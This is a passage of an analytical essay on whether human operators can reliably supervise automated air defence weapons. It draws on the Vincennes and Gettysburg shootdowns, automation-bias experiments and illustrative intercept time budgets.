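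| The computer gives a track a new number | The old number disappears, or reappears on something else | A question about the old number gets an answer about another aircraft |
| A symbol hides doubt | A definite label, such as "F-14" | Somebody inferred the type from one weak signal |
| Nobody reports a fault | A normal display | The evidence on the display is worth much less than it seems |

An unreported fault is especially dangerous because it changes what the display means without changing how it looks. Suppose that one unidentified track in 11 is a missile and the other ten are friendly jets. If one jet in 100 fails to answer an IFF question, silence is 100 times as likely from a missile as from a jet, and a silent track has a 91% chance of being a missile. If a fault on the ship loses half of all replies, silence is only about twice as likely from a missile, and the chance falls to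 17%. An operator who does not know about the fault will still believe it is 91%.

### What Aegis recorded on USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. About seven minutes later, the cruiser destroyed the Airbus A300 with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

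Aegis records its data on tape, so Fogarty's team could compare the crew's memories with the recorded data. The tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily inside its air corridor and answering IFF queries with only one code, 6760 in Mode 3, a mode that both civil and military aircraft use. The ship's report after the engagement described an F-14 fighter descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots and sending code 1100 in Mode 2, a military mode. The airliner was at 13,500 feet and flying at 383 knots when the first missile reached it.

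Standing orders required crews to treat every track that originated in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and a Vincennes operator entered that identity as the aircraft crossed the coast. Later, around three minutes after take-off, the sailor who supervised identification announced the Mode 2 code, which US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s.

The inquiry's explanation for the false code depends on how the IFF console handled distance. The console accepted replies only from a chosen distance, which did not change as the selected aircraft moved. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the console continued to accept replies from the area around Bandar Abbas. A military aircraft parked there could have replied, and unusual atmospheric conditions that day could have carried its signal to the ship. The investigators could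 not confirm which aircraft it was.

Another operator repeated the IFF query and got only the Mode 3 reply. By then several people had heard "F-14" over their headsets, and a sailor had attached that label to the track on the large screens. The label did not show that it was based on a momentary signal. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge this, but the label stayed on the track.

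The crew's accounts of altitude are harder to explain.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the Aegis data (feet) | Altitude according to the crew (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 7,000 | 7,000, in a radio warning to the aircraft |
| 20 | about 10,000 | 10,000, in a radio warning |
| 15 | about 11,000 | 11,000 in one sailor's memory, 7,700 in another's |
| 10, at missile launch | 12,950 | 10,000 and falling in one sailor's memory, 7,800 in another's |
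| 8, at impact | 13,500 | 7,000, in two sailors' memories |

The ship had recorded the radio warnings, so those figures are certain. The reports of a descent went over an internal voice circuit that is not in the inquiry's list of recorded channels, and the evidence for them is testimony. Some witnesses mixed up the order of events. One sailor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles, but according to the tapes it passed through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell into the sea. Rogers and the officer advising him on the air battle testified that they heard about a descent before the launch, and the inquiry accepted this.

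Neither Rogers nor the adviser checked the aircraft's altitude. Rogers's display was showing the gunboats, so he relied on the adviser, who relied on the sailors' reports, although the adviser's console would have shown the altitude increasing. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked. Even with the correct altitude, the unanswered radio warnings, the military airfield and the closing range would have remained reasons to suspect the aircraft.

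### A number that changed hands

One theory is that the descent the crew reported was real but was made by another aircraft. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, numbered the same aircraft 4131 and reported it over Link 11, the data link the ships shared. The Vincennes's computer identified both tracks as the same aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, a British destroyer used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, over the Gulf of Oman.

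According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers then asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the other aircraft. *The Vincennes incident*, a paper in the Naval Postgraduate School's archive, uses the official data to examine how much the exchange of numbers could have contributed. The tapes offer some support for this explanation. They show a Vincennes operator selecting 4474 for about five seconds while that aircraft was flying at 448 knots, very close to the 445 knots the ship later reported for an airliner flying at about 380.

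Fogarty's team reasoned that no second aircraft had carried the number 4131, and so concluded that no mix-up of track numbers had occurred. But the mix-up theory concerns a second aircraft that carried 4474, so this reasoning does not refute it.

The inquiry's timeline is a better objection. The number 4474 disappeared from the cruiser's system 40 seconds after the operator selected it. According to the inquiry, the captain began to receive wrong altitudes only after that, in the last half minute before the decision to fire. The sailor who made most of the descent reports also remembered noticing the change of number while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away. Others remembered a descent beginning 20 to 25 miles out, when 4474 was probably still in the system. Asking about the wrong number might therefore have started the belief that the aircraft was descending, but it does not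 easily explain the repeated reports near the end.

The inquiry also suggested that the sailor may have called out the falling range and listeners may have taken it for altitude, or that the sailor may have read one figure for the other. At 12 miles the airliner was at about 12,000 feet, so "twelve" was correct for both range and altitude. A listener who then took "eleven, ten, nine" to mean thousands of feet would have imagined an aircraft losing 1,000 feet per mile, the rate Crist gives for the reported descent. No recording exists to confirm this explanation, but it requires only one confusion between two numbers and fits the final reports better than the track-number theory does.

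### Display design or crew stress

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's reports differed so much from the data. They offered the explanation of "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced that they face a particular threat unconsciously reject or distort evidence that does not fit it. The crew had reasons for such a conviction. Intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. One of the ship's two large guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear threw books and loose equipment across the room. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, the crew had come to see the airliner as the spearhead of a coordinated attack from the air and the sea.

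In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding puts more weight on the display. The large screens could not show live altitude, so operators had to read it from a small block of figures on their own consoles and compare figures from different moments to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had served on ships with earlier systems during the Vietnam War. In the 1970s he argued for an indicator of how fast altitude was changing, but RCA did not add one. Captain Kristen Dotterway, who reconstructed the exchange of track numbers, also blamed a poor interface, and Ding adds that the computer should have alerted operators when it renumbered a track. By Ding's count, the official report refers to Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

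The console recordings also show that the officer coordinating the ship's air defence repeatedly pressed "engage" without first selecting a weapon, and the system kept prompting for one. Meanwhile, a sailor at another console pressed the guidance-radar request button more than 20 times. This could mean that the sequence was badly designed or that the officer had too little practice. Crist described this officer as inexperienced and qualified only through on-the-job training, so the button presses are weak evidence for either explanation.

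The radio warnings are more useful evidence. The sailors who issued them worked in the same room, under much the same stress, and read out correct altitudes that rose from one warning to the next. The altitude could therefore be found on the displays even under stress. But each warning required only the current altitude. To know that the aircraft was climbing, somebody also had to remember an earlier one, which is difficult in a loud room during a gun battle. An arrow beside the track showing that the aircraft was climbing would have removed the need to remember.

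Stress probably explains why nobody checked the reports, but checking also took effort because of the display. The display deserves more weight in deciding what to change, because a navy can redesign a screen but cannot remove the stress of combat. Crowe insisted that Aegis had worked as designed, but he too recommended looking for a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

Better altitude displays would not have corrected the F-14 label, however, or made anyone speak up. Two crew members on the Sides thought the track was an airliner carrying pilgrims and said they had told the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember hearing it. The Naval History and Heritage Command writes that the frigate's captain, David Carlson, also thought it was an airliner but kept quiet because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis system, had better information. The official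 report gives weaker evidence for this. It records that he judged the track not to be a threat, partly because of an F-14's limited ability to attack ships, which suggests that he had not ruled out a fighter. Either way, the Vincennes received no correction from the Sides, whose crew could see that the aircraft was climbing.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The Vincennes crew had accurate data and did not use it, whereas some of the data never reached the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg, which fired on two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), issued on 4 December 2025, dates the incident to 22 December 2024 but gives no clock times. Air Force Times, working from the investigation, puts the two launches at 11.25 to 11.26 pm UTC on 21 December, which was already 22 December in the Red Sea.

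The Gettysburg commanded the air defence of the group of ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. It had rejoined the group only days before and had operated with the other ships on just seven of the previous 45 days. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship took no part in planning that night's air strikes by the carrier's jets against the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships in the area.

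Several of the systems that mark friendly aircraft were unreliable. Link 16, a data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been failing for weeks, and that evening it was down from about 6 pm until just after 9 pm. The IFF system sometimes showed old replies, failed to display Mode 5 (the current encrypted mode), or failed to match its replies with tracks from Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines radar data from several ships. The Indian air power research centre CAPSS (2026) writes that all three systems had known problems when the ship deployed. Business Insider similarly reports that early in the deployment the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the ship's ability to exchange data.

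The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF system was failing. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that both IFF and Link 16 were working. The crew therefore had no reason to discount a missing reply, as in the calculation above.

Other sources of information were poor. The ship's helicopter was landing, so the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the launches. A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. The Houthis had responded to the strikes sooner than the crew expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, and the carrier's air wing had reassigned some of the returning strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern.

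As the jets came back to land, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser came to believe every friendly aircraft was already on deck. They therefore had little reason to think a fast object approaching the carrier was friendly. The ship's tactical picture showed the jets as "unknown", and the crew then mistook them for Houthi cruise missiles.

The first jet, an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other aircraft, was approaching the carrier when its crew saw a missile leave the cruiser Gettysburg. They assumed it was aimed at a drone until it turned towards them, and both ejected before it struck. About a minute later, the cruiser fired a second missile at another F/A-18. Its crew accelerated, watched the missile's motor burn out and felt their aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. Both crews survived. The cruiser also targeted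 a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

Accurate information was available elsewhere in the group by the time the ship fired. At 11.25 the group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces, on an object that others had labelled a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The two launches came about a minute apart, so only a very quick order could have helped the second jet. The third jet was still at risk, and the public accounts do not explain why the cruiser did not fire on it.

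### Where intent and behaviour parted

People decided to fire on both ships, and in both cases the missiles went where they were sent. If there was an intent gap in either case, something in the system must have contributed to it earlier, through the information the system gave the people who made the decision.

On the Vincennes, the equipment's behaviour differed only partly from the operator's intent. The identification supervisor meant to interrogate the airliner, but the console kept receiving signals from an airfield, even though it was working as its designers intended. The wrong altitude is a less clear example, because the system held and displayed the correct figure and the error arose among the people reporting it.

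An operator, following a standing order, labelled the track an assumed enemy. The ship's stored rules applied that label automatically only to tracks above 55,000 feet and at 1,150 knots or more, far higher and faster than an airliner flies. Fogarty's team concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. People introduced much of the error, so the case gives little support to the idea that putting human judgement between sensor and weapon always makes the outcome safer.

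The Gettysburg case meets the test more fully. Everyone wanted the ship's IFF and data links to mark friendly jets as friendly, but these systems left the jets marked as unknown. The published accounts do not show whether software or a person changed the classification from "unknown" to "cruise missile". If software did, the system contributed a wrong classification, and if a person did, the system still failed to provide the evidence that would most likely have prevented the error.

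Another safeguard may have failed for the same reason. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unofficial commentary from before the investigation's release, states that the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 question before any missile launch and cannot fire at a target that gives a valid answer. If this is right, the ship received no valid answer from either jet. Such a lock is a weak second check when the first identification relied on the same IFF equipment. Two independent checks that each miss one friendly aircraft in 100 would both miss only one in 10,000, but if both depend on one faulty receiver, the rate stays near one in 100.

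The crew could have compensated by asking the carrier by voice how many jets were still in the air. Voice contact was also unreliable that night, since the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information and people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. But a crew that knew its IFF was failing would have had much more reason to ask.

### The captain and the fleet-wide fault

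The Navy's investigators placed most of the blame on the Gettysburg's captain. They found that the decision to fire was wrong given "the totality of information available" and that he had "low situational awareness", which his team could not help him restore. Press accounts quote their judgement slightly differently, as "neither responsible nor prudent" in TWZ and "neither reasonable nor prudent" in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025.

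"Low situational awareness" is a weak explanation on its own. Safety researchers such as Sidney Dekker have objected that investigators often use the phrase to mean only that a person did not know something that became obvious afterwards. Here the investigators were more specific, concluding that the captain could have understood and reduced two problems, the condition of the ship's systems and the limited skill of its watch teams. Whether that is fair depends on what he knew about the faults and when, and the public version of the report is heavily redacted.

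The standard was also stricter than the one Fogarty's team had applied to Rogers. They judged Rogers by the information he had and used, including false reports from his crew, and concluded that he had acted prudently. The later investigators judged the Gettysburg's captain by everything he could have known. Rogers would probably have fared worse by that standard, because the correct altitude was on a console beside him. The Gettysburg's captain might have fared better by the 1988 standard, because his crew told him the targets were missiles and his equipment did not contradict them.

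When the Navy released the investigation, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed "across the board". The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. More than 30 of its surface warships took part in the fighting, and Business Insider mentions only one other friendly-fire incident in the Red Sea, in which a German warship fired at an American drone and missed. If many ships had the fault and only one shot down a friendly jet, the fault alone did not cause the loss, which supports the finding that the Gettysburg's crew and captain contributed. But few of the other ships can have faced the same combination of a failed link, a late change of plan and jets landing at night just after a missile attack, and some may have been luckier.

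A captain can be wrong to trust an IFF system he had reason to doubt, even if the Navy was also wrong to send ships into combat with a fault their crews did not know about. The investigators wrote that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented the shot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed the report, admitted that he had failed to assess how much risk the strike group had accumulated from its equipment and its limited proficiency. The published version redacts the penalties, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone above the ship or anyone responsible for the software was penalised.

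## Whether the operator can intervene in time

The main safety argument for supervised autonomy is that an operator can stop the weapon when it is about to make a mistake. To do so, the operator must notice that something is wrong, have grounds to doubt the system, have enough time to act, and have a control that stops the engagement.

The argument holds only if all four premises do. If each premise holds nine times in ten, given that the ones before it hold, all four hold only about two times in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66). If one fails completely, strengthening the others does not help, since even an alert and sceptical operator cannot recall a missile that has already hit.

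### Noticing that something is wrong

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force worried that radar operators hunting submarines missed more contacts the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory by having volunteers watch a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. Their detection rate fell by roughly 10 to 15% within the first half-hour, an effect psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*.

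The supervisor of an air defence weapon has a harder task than Mackworth's volunteers. A double jump looks different from a single one, but a friendly jet that the computer has labelled a missile looks just like a missile. The supervisor also waits much longer. In 2004 the general in charge of the US Army's air defence centre asked researchers how to make operators vigilant at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who worked on the answer, considers it unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance from people who monitor automated systems. He adds that operators who watch instead of doing the work are slower to detect an abnormal situation and to take back control.

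In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) tested active-duty personnel with formal training in finding threats on the sea floor, whereas most vigilance research uses students. They analysed data from 36 people, who each searched four sets of sonar images, in sessions of up to three hours, during about 24 hours awake. In three of the sessions, software circled possible targets, but it missed some real ones and circled some harmless objects.

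With the software's help, participants' accuracy stayed level through the night, but their confidence became a less reliable sign that they were right, and their trust in the software fell. This is a mixed result for supervision, because an operator who overrules a machine has to know which of their own judgements to rely on. The experiment cannot show whether the software protected tired people from errors, since the only session without it came before they were tired. Searching sonar images for hours is also very different from judging a radar track in seconds.

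Reliable automation makes errors harder to catch. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. This may be because operators rarely see a reliable system fail, and so come to believe it is always right. If a system misjudges one track in 10,000, for example, an operator who sees 50 tracks a shift will meet an error about once in 200 shifts.

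### Grounds to doubt the system

An operator who notices an odd track still needs a reason to think the computer's assessment of it is wrong. That reason can come from checking the data behind the assessment or from information the computer lacks, such as a change to the flight schedule. An operator with neither can only guess, and most guesses that contradict a generally reliable system will be wrong.

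Early experiments on this problem in weapons control involved the Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile. In the early 2000s the Navy was designing a version that operators could redirect in flight. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested how much a computer should help operators choose which missile to send to a new target. They trained 64 engineering students for about 90 minutes and gave them printed mock-ups of the display. One version showed only data on each missile, while the other also highlighted suggested solutions.

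More automation did not necessarily improve the students' decisions, and the experiment showed a potential for automation bias. The design therefore automated as little of the retargeting decision as possible. Each student completed two trials on paper, which was enough to guide an early design but not to estimate how often an operator at a real console would accept a bad suggestion.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues tested how time pressure affected people doing a missile-strike planning task. Participants under pressure used the automation significantly more often, but their overall problem-solving strategies did not change significantly.

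*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant saw ten pictures of partly obscured aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser described as an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was randomly right or wrong, and the participant could change their answer.

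Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. However, the switching rate shows how much the advice influenced participants, not how often they were wrong, because some switched to the right answer. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 out of 5 practice pictures right, barely better than chance, so they had little reason to prefer their own judgement.

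In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. They focused on the easier rounds, in which the visible features were enough to find the right answer. Across all of these rounds, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the civilians in 9.0%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%.

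The cadets were better at recognising the aircraft, with 77% correct during practice against the civilians' 52%, but the difference in bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The cadets also took account of how well the adviser had been tested, as one would want a weapon's supervisor to do. They switched nearly twice as often when it had supposedly undergone extensive testing as when it was still in testing, whereas the civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases. The comparison cannot establish that military training caused these differences, because the cadets differ from civilians in other ways and took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar.

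The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of rounds, and see this as aversion to algorithms. These figures are hard to interpret because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and about four-ninths of those rounds had AI advice. That makes about 524 easy rounds with advice, close to the 516 in the analysis. If so, a cadet who was right from the start, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected the advice.

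People defer to a machine's advice far more when they cannot check it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave an opinion that, unknown to them, was random. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

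In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72% before the advice to 54% after the robot disagreed. In an online experiment with 423 people, they reversed it 67% of the time, and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. Participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, so haste does not explain these results.

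Participants who deferred to the robot may not have been reasoning carelessly. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time and believes the robot is right 80% of the time. When the two disagree, that belief implies a (0.8 × 0.3)/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%, chance that the robot is right, so the person should switch. The robot was actually right half the time, which lowers the chance to 30%. In the online experiment, participants rated the robot as better at the task than they were, and they received no feedback that could have corrected them. Patriot crews in 2003, trained to trust the system, were in a similar position.

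### From students to trained crews

None of these participants was a qualified air defence operator, and qualified operators might do better or worse. Experience probably helps. The 2026 medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

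Real consequences may also make people more careful. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a 2026 study of face matching, found that participants performed much worse when the AI was wrong, but noted that they had little incentive to scrutinise its advice because their mistakes harmed nobody. An air defence crew has a strong incentive to avoid killing friendly forces, but also to fire if it believes a missile is coming towards it.

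The aircraft and drone experiments probably make people look more independent than crews are, because participants committed to an answer before they heard the machine's. The face-matching study cites preliminary evidence that answering first reduces overreliance. A Patriot operator sees the computer's classification first and may never form a separate opinion.

The aircraft experiments also had a different default from automatic mode, because bad advice had an effect only if the participant changed their answer. Semi-automatic mode is similar, but in automatic mode the operator can let a bad shot through by doing nothing. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that their design could not measure such errors of omission.

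Simulators with real consoles and qualified crews come closer to the real task, and researchers can insert a misclassified aircraft and see who catches it. But crews know that a simulator session will contain an emergency, so they are likely to be more alert than on a quiet night months into a deployment. Together, the experiments are good evidence that people often accept wrong advice from machines, and that experts do so less often but still do it. They do not establish how often an Aegis or Patriot crew would accept wrong advice.

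### A time budget

The hypothetical sea-skimming missile described earlier appears on the ship's radar at 25 kilometres. The table below shows how much time remains for a person who must approve the shot, at the missile's original speed of 300 metres a second and at 700 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound.

The times are illustrative and do not describe a real ship. They assume the crew wants to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away, so that debris is less likely to hit the ship and the guns have a chance to shoot the missile down if the interceptor misses. They also assume the interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second.

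| Time budget (seconds) | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first detection to impact | 83 | 36 |
| From first detection until the missile is 5 km away | 67 | 29 |
| Confirm the track | −5 | −5 |
| Classify and identify it | −10 | −10 |
| Prepare and launch the interceptor | −5 | −5 |
| Interceptor's flight out to 5 km | −5 | −5 |
| **Left for the decision** | **42** | **4** |

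The faster missile travels a little over twice as fast as the slower one but leaves only about a tenth as much time for a decision, because the other steps take 25 seconds in both cases. If identification took 15 seconds instead of 10, the officer would still have 37 seconds to decide on the slower missile, but the ship would be too late to stop the faster one at 5 kilometres. If the captain wants time to fire a second interceptor in case the first misses, and needs 5 seconds to see whether it has, there are about 22 seconds to decide on the slower missile and no time for a second shot at the faster one.

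In automatic mode, the operator's time to intervene runs from when the track is identified until the interceptor reaches it. On the same assumptions, this is about 20 seconds for the slower missile and 11 for the faster one. Against the faster track, an operator has more time to veto a shot in automatic mode than to approve one in semi-automatic mode, because the interceptor is already in flight while the operator decides. Most of that extra time is useful only if the operator can abort the interceptor after launch.

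Figures from the Red Sea fit within this range. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US naval forces in the region, told CBS in early 2024 that a Houthi anti-ship ballistic missile took about 75 seconds from launch to impact. The Palestine Chronicle quoted him as adding that a destroyer's captain had "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot it down. Task & Purpose reported that the crew of the destroyer USS Carney had seconds to detect a missile and decide how to engage it.

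Sometimes an operator has too little time to intervene. According to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, a cruise missile came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in January 2024 before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. Earlier missiles had come no closer than about eight miles. At 300 metres a second, a missile eight miles away is 43 seconds from impact, and one a mile away is about 5 seconds from impact. A defence that waited for a person to study the track at one mile would probably have failed.

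Operators have the least time against objects that few friendly aircraft resemble, since airliners do not fly at 700 metres a second and fighters rarely do so close to the sea. The danger arises when the system labels a slow aircraft as a fast missile. A jet at 230 metres a second needs 109 seconds to cover 25 kilometres, and a crew that knows it is a jet has no reason to hurry. But a crew that believes it is a missile will act within the time a missile would allow. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and the one near Karbala had only seconds, because their screens showed the aircraft as missiles. A wrong classification can therefore remove both the operator's reasons to doubt it and the time to look for any.

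### A control that works

A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight, which seems to satisfy the last premise. After the loss of the US Navy F/A-18 in April 2003, an Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement. The board thought there was enough evidence after the launch to justify terminating it. Hawley calls the board's judgment an obvious case of hindsight bias and considers the reprimand unwarranted.

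The timing supports Hawley. The director had a way to abort the missiles but could hardly have used it in the ten seconds or less before they struck. He had meant only to prepare, so he would have had to realise that his order had launched them, find the evidence against a track that two batteries had reported, and get an abort order to the crew that had fired.

Some weapons give the operator less opportunity to intervene. A Phalanx gun can fire up to 75 rounds in the second an operator takes to react, and nobody can call them back. On a ship, the order to stop must also reach the right person, who must then act on it. This took almost five minutes on USS Gettysburg.

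Stopping a shot is also hard to undo. With a margin of 4 seconds, an operator who halts the engagement of a real missile and then reconsiders will probably be too late to fire again. An operator who knows this has reason to hesitate before halting an engagement, even if the control works perfectly.

### Is supervision a formality?

After some 35 years of work on Patriot, Hawley concluded that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". US policy has long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but he says that nobody has clearly defined the term and that in practice decision-makers are satisfied with "a warm body" at the console. Better training would help, but Hawley is no longer sure what training would be adequate. He places current systems on a "dangerous middle ground", where the machine is too unreliable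 to work without a person, who cannot be relied on to catch its mistakes.

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that human control over particular targeting decisions has become meaningless, both because the systems' speed and complexity leave operators unable to deliberate and because decades of small delegations have gradually reduced what control consists of. Bode and Watts write that operators now have "minimal but impossibly complex roles", with little to do until they must suddenly understand the whole situation.

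Bode and Watts also worry about precedent. At least 89 countries' armed forces use air defence systems, and if everyone accepts this kind of supervision as normal, diplomats may write the same low standard into any treaty on autonomous weapons. Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and can question the system's judgement. These requirements largely match the first two premises, and they add that operators should be able to abort. They do not list time separately, although operators need it to use what they know, question the system or abort.

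The account of how control erodes is persuasive, but the cases cannot show how often it happens. The four systems were chosen because people had died, so the study includes no examples of supervision that worked. Some of the cases also fit the argument poorly. The crew of USS Vincennes had time to discuss the track, and Aegis displayed the correct altitude. They made a terrible decision while firmly in control, which is a different problem from automation that leaves people with only nominal control.

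Defenders of supervision can point to its long use. Kahn and colleagues write that Patriot and Aegis have been widely regarded as successful since the late 1980s, despite notable disasters. According to Defense One (2025), the Houthis attacked US Navy warships 170 times in 15 months. The War Zone reports that the destroyer USS Spruance shot down three anti-ship ballistic missiles and other weapons on one deployment. The Gettysburg incident is the only publicly known case from those months of a US ship firing on friendly aircraft.

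One such case in 170 attacks is a rate of 0.6%, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Even this range is hard to interpret, because a ship can shoot down a friendly jet only if one is nearby, and nobody has published how many of the attacks took place with friendly jets close to the ship. If there were ten, the rate under those conditions was one in ten. The record also depends on the radar, the rules, the pilots' discipline and the crew, so it could be good even if no operator had ever caught a mistake by the system.

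A better argument for supervision relies on selective automation, such as limits on where the system may fire by itself or on how fast a target must be flying. With such limits, the system will make fewer dangerous errors for the operator to catch. People can also do much of their work before the shooting starts. In the hours before the destroyer USS Stockdale came under attack, its crew sent data to specialists ashore and adjusted the ship's radar at least three times, Cooper told the conference that Defense One covered. Bode and Watts accept that earlier decisions matter, but they consider control at the moment of use decisive. When a missile leaves 4 seconds for a decision, the earlier choices are likely to matter more.

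Hawley would accept much of this. He asks for prudent use of automation by expert crews who know that the system can be wrong. He also points to organisations that do complex and dangerous work reliably, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear submarine crews, though he does not count Patriot units among them. The disagreement is about how far to rely on the veto. An unreliable veto is still worth having as a last check on a system that seldom endangers friendly aircraft, but it is a poor reason to switch on automatic fire in crowded airspace.

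### Vetoes that leave no record

The most direct test would be to count the wrong engagements that operators have stopped, because accidents alone don't show how often supervision works. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Supervision worked half the time if crews stopped two other wrong engagements, but 99% of the time if they stopped 198.

The public record offers few, if any, well-documented cases in which an operator stopped an automatic engagement of a friendly aircraft in time. In early April 2003, officers in two Patriot crews chose not to launch at false or misclassified tracks, but that is different from stopping a weapon that was about to fire by itself. Hawley heard of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, but he does not explain what prevented the shots.

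The absence of public reports of operators stopping mistaken engagements is weak evidence that such vetoes are rare. A shootdown leaves wreckage, bereaved families and an inquiry, but a successful veto may leave only an entry in a classified log, and the crew may never learn that the track was friendly. Civil aviation has dealt with a similar problem by collecting reports of near misses, which American pilots and controllers have been able to submit confidentially to NASA since 1976. Without a comparable scheme for air defence, outsiders cannot tell whether successful vetoes are common or never happen. Armed forces are better placed to find out, and their confidence in supervision would be more convincing if they published even rough totals.

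Test ranges are another source of evidence, because testers know which aircraft are friendly and can count both the errors and how many of them the crew catches. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of Patriot's software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. He gives no numbers, but this is some of the most relevant evidence available, since it involves Patriot crews who served after the Army had changed its training. It suggests that crews still find it difficult to notice errors and doubt the system, even when they know they are being watched.

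A useful count would also include the correct engagements that operators stopped by mistake, since a crew that vetoed everything would never shoot down a friendly aircraft. Suppose an operator stops 90% of wrong engagements and 5% of right ones. If one engagement in 1,000 is wrong, this operator will let about 55 real threats through for every friendly aircraft saved. But Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003. The same operator would on average have stopped 1.8 of those two wrong engagements and 0.45 of the nine right ones.

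## Weapons that search: drones, loitering munitions and boats

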